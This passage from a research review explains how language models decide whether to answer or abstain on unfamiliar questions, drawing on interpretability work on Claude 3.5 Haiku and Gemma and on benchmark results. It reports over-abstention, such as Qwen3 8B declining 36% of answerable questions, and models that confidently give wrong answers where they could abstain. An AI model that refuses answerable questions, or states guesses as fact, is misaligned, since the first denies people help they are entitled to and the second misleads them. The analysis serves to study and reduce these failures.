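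We would expect these results if fine-tuning linked abstention to a signal that the base model already had. They also relate to Ghosal and colleagues' proposal that models can neglect the subject. In the Gemma models, attention first gathers a name's parts at its last word and later carries facts about it to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the unknown-name component suppressed this later step. So besides triggering abstention, the signal also seems to reduce how much the model retrieves about the name.

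### How Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to abstain

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a default response works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, many of which represent a recognisable concept, and used it to work out which features activate or suppress others. They then tested their conclusions by changing the features' strength in the real model.

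The main example concerns Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Given an unfinished sentence about the sport he plays, Haiku completes it with "pickleball". When a user asks the same thing in a conversation, Haiku replies that it is sorry but can't find a record of him. The missing fact is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the format. Fine-tuning trained the model to avoid guessing in conversations.

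Lindsey and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows:

1. Features that respond to any conversation between a person and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. These are therefore on by default, whatever the user asks.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, apparently also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognises the name, as with Michael Jordan, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
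4. The model can then name the sport. With Batkin, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, and they outweigh other features that favour naming a sport.

This closely resembles the small calculation in the theory section, where a fixed preference determined the response unless knowledge outweighed it. The model abstains by default, so no part of it has to detect that Batkin is unfamiliar. Gemma 2, by contrast, has a component that becomes active on unfamiliar names. The two descriptions are compatible, since Haiku also has features for unknown names, but they suggest that a model can register unfamiliarity through either the presence of one signal or the absence of another.

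The interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. With its default abstention suppressed, the model evidently guessed based only on the type of answer the question called for. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

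But strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku abstain on Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect, and Lindsey and colleagues infer that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes. The work is good evidence that Haiku has a default of this kind, but it doesn't establish how often that default decides what the model says.

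### A familiar name and a missing fact

The same mechanism may explain how a model can fail to abstain. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and an author of the paper that reports these examples, Haiku said it couldn't confidently name one.

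Lindsey and colleagues found that several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. None of the "known answer" features was active for Batson. When they weakened these features enough in the question about Karpathy, Haiku abstained. Recognising the name had apparently suppressed Haiku's default of abstaining, even though the model didn't have the fact it needed.

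This is a single error, but it fits what Cheang and colleagues found in Llama, where training on refusals hardly carried over to errors based on real associations. It also shows that a signal that applies to a whole person or film can't separate the facts a model has about, for example, Karpathy from the ones it lacks. A better signal may exist, since Ferrando and colleagues also found components that seemed to represent uncertainty and predicted wrong answers.

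### How often released models guess

Studies of a model's internal features cover only a few prompts or kinds of name, so they don't show how often models abstain in general. Measuring that requires benchmarks that count abstentions separately from errors. One is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions are flawed.

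Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to compare OpenAI's o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which the *GPT-5 System Card* lists as its successor. *KGHaluBench* (2026) similarly compares Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It counts a response as correct at this stage if it matches a description of the person or thing in the question. The last column of the table shows how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. The *KGHaluBench* abstention rates were calculated by subtracting the other two categories from 100%.

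| Benchmark | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| *KGHaluBench* | Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 96% |
| *KGHaluBench* | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 49% |

In each pair, the models gave about the same number of correct answers, but one guessed on nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly, while the other often abstained. The number of questions a model can answer correctly therefore doesn't determine how it responds to the rest. The hypothesis predicts this result, but many other differences in training could also produce it.

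*Know2Guess* (2026) found an even larger contrast. Its questions include some that a model should answer and some on which it should abstain. Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 44% and 41% of the answerable questions, but Mistral abstained on 94% of the questions it should not have answered, and Llama on only 11%.

*Know2Guess* also measured needless abstention. Qwen3 8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. The newer Qwen3.5 9B separated the two groups much better, abstaining on 92% and 6% respectively. Some of the abstentions counted as needless may have been appropriate, because a small model may not know the answer to an answerable question.

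*KGHaluBench* criticizes GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 for over-abstaining because they declined about half of its questions. A high abstention rate alone doesn't show that a model abstains too often. To find out, one would have to make the models answer the questions they declined and count how many answers were right.

### The newest models

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a harder benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The questions cover professional and academic subjects, such as law, health and software engineering, and models must answer from memory. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower the score. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of failures that were wrong answers. This is the same measure as in the last column above, except that partly correct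 answers also count as failures.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested, at 28%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high, so when these two models lacked the answer, they usually gave a wrong one instead of declining.

A year later, the differences between leading models were still large. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, with a score of 54, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised set of questions from October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers but came third, with 46. The next table adds two earlier results on the original questions, which Artificial Analysis listed in April and September 2026. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point or two, and the hallucination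 rates by slightly more.

| Questions | Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Original, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. The Gemini result also suggests that a developer can quickly change how a model responds by default to questions it cannot answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was above 84% on the original questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% on the revised ones. The change of questions makes the comparison inexact, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

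A model can have a low hallucination rate without being reliable, since one that abstained on everything would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but its overall score wasn't among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%. The rate describes a model's default behavior quite well, but we also need its accuracy to know whether it abstains on the right questions.

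### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Many models still guess even though developers can make them abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way most benchmarks score them. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right, as under Kang and colleagues' penalising scheme. A model that guessed 3,650 birthdays it didn't know would, on average, gain about ten points and make about 3,640 false statements, while one that abstained would gain no points.

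"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. So if two models know exactly the same things, the one that always guesses will rank above the one that admits uncertainty. The SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini roughly fit this case. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, 24% to 22%, but it also gives 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so a penalty of only 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order.

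Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a graded scale, but they judged that it could still rank "I don't know" below a fairly good response that contained a hallucination. They therefore doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

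They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. A model could then guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. The arithmetic is the same as for the rewards discussed earlier. With a penalty of 3, for instance, answering makes sense only above 75% confidence.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later version of the paper, tested this idea using SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

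With the ordinary questions, this method reduced errors in all four models but also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the method improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. For the zero penalty, they changed the method so that the model always picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

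The models abstained more often when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was higher, unlike those in *Honesty over Accuracy*, but they didn't abstain enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the prompt made abstaining the better choice when a model was less than 75% confident.

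Instructions in the prompt can also override a cautious default learned in training. When models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. It must therefore usually abstain on some questions it could answer correctly.

The arithmetic behind the argument about incentives is convincing, but benchmarks affect models' behaviour only indirectly. Developers have to choose data, methods or finished models by benchmark score, or use the same scoring as a reward in reinforcement learning. The second route probably has the stronger effect, since Wei and colleagues eliminated abstention in Llama by rewarding it no more than a wrong answer. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its SimpleQA accuracy was slightly lower than its predecessor's, so a small loss of accuracy evidently doesn't always prevent a release.

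Kalai and colleagues' scoring argument suggests why developers might end up with labels and rewards that favour guessing. The blind-guess hypothesis describes how training on those labels and rewards gives a model the habit of answering unfamiliar questions.

### The missing labels

To test the hypothesis on a released model, researchers would need to know which of its fine-tuning questions were unfamiliar and what labels they had. Developers don't publish this information for the models discussed here, though they sometimes describe it in general terms. Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's report on Gemma 2, which mentions adding data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucinations, and they note that Meta documented a similar process for Llama 3.1.

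Yet Gemma 2 9B abstained on only about 2.5% of the *KGHaluBench* questions, while Llama 3.1 8B abstained on about 31%. The hypothesis could explain Gemma's low rate. Becker and colleagues found that a few hundred refusals had little effect when the other training answers contained unfamiliar claims, and Google's data may have had the same problem. But Google may also have trained Gemma to abstain on a different kind of question, or rewarded confident answers in reinforcement learning. Gemma's signal of unfamiliarity might also be weaker than Llama's. The abstention rates are consistent with all of these explanations.

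The studies of internal features have the same limitation. They examine models after training and find a signal connected to a response, but they can't identify which examples created the connection. In Haiku, it could have come from the labels on unfamiliar questions or from the rewards in a later stage of training.

Gemma 2 would suit a direct test because Google has released its base model. If Google also released the fine-tuning data, researchers could use the base model to identify the unfamiliar questions, change only their labels, and repeat the fine-tuning. They could then see whether the abstention rate rose from 2.5%, and whether the unknown-name component had more influence on whether the model abstained. For Claude and GPT models, outside researchers would also need access to the base models.
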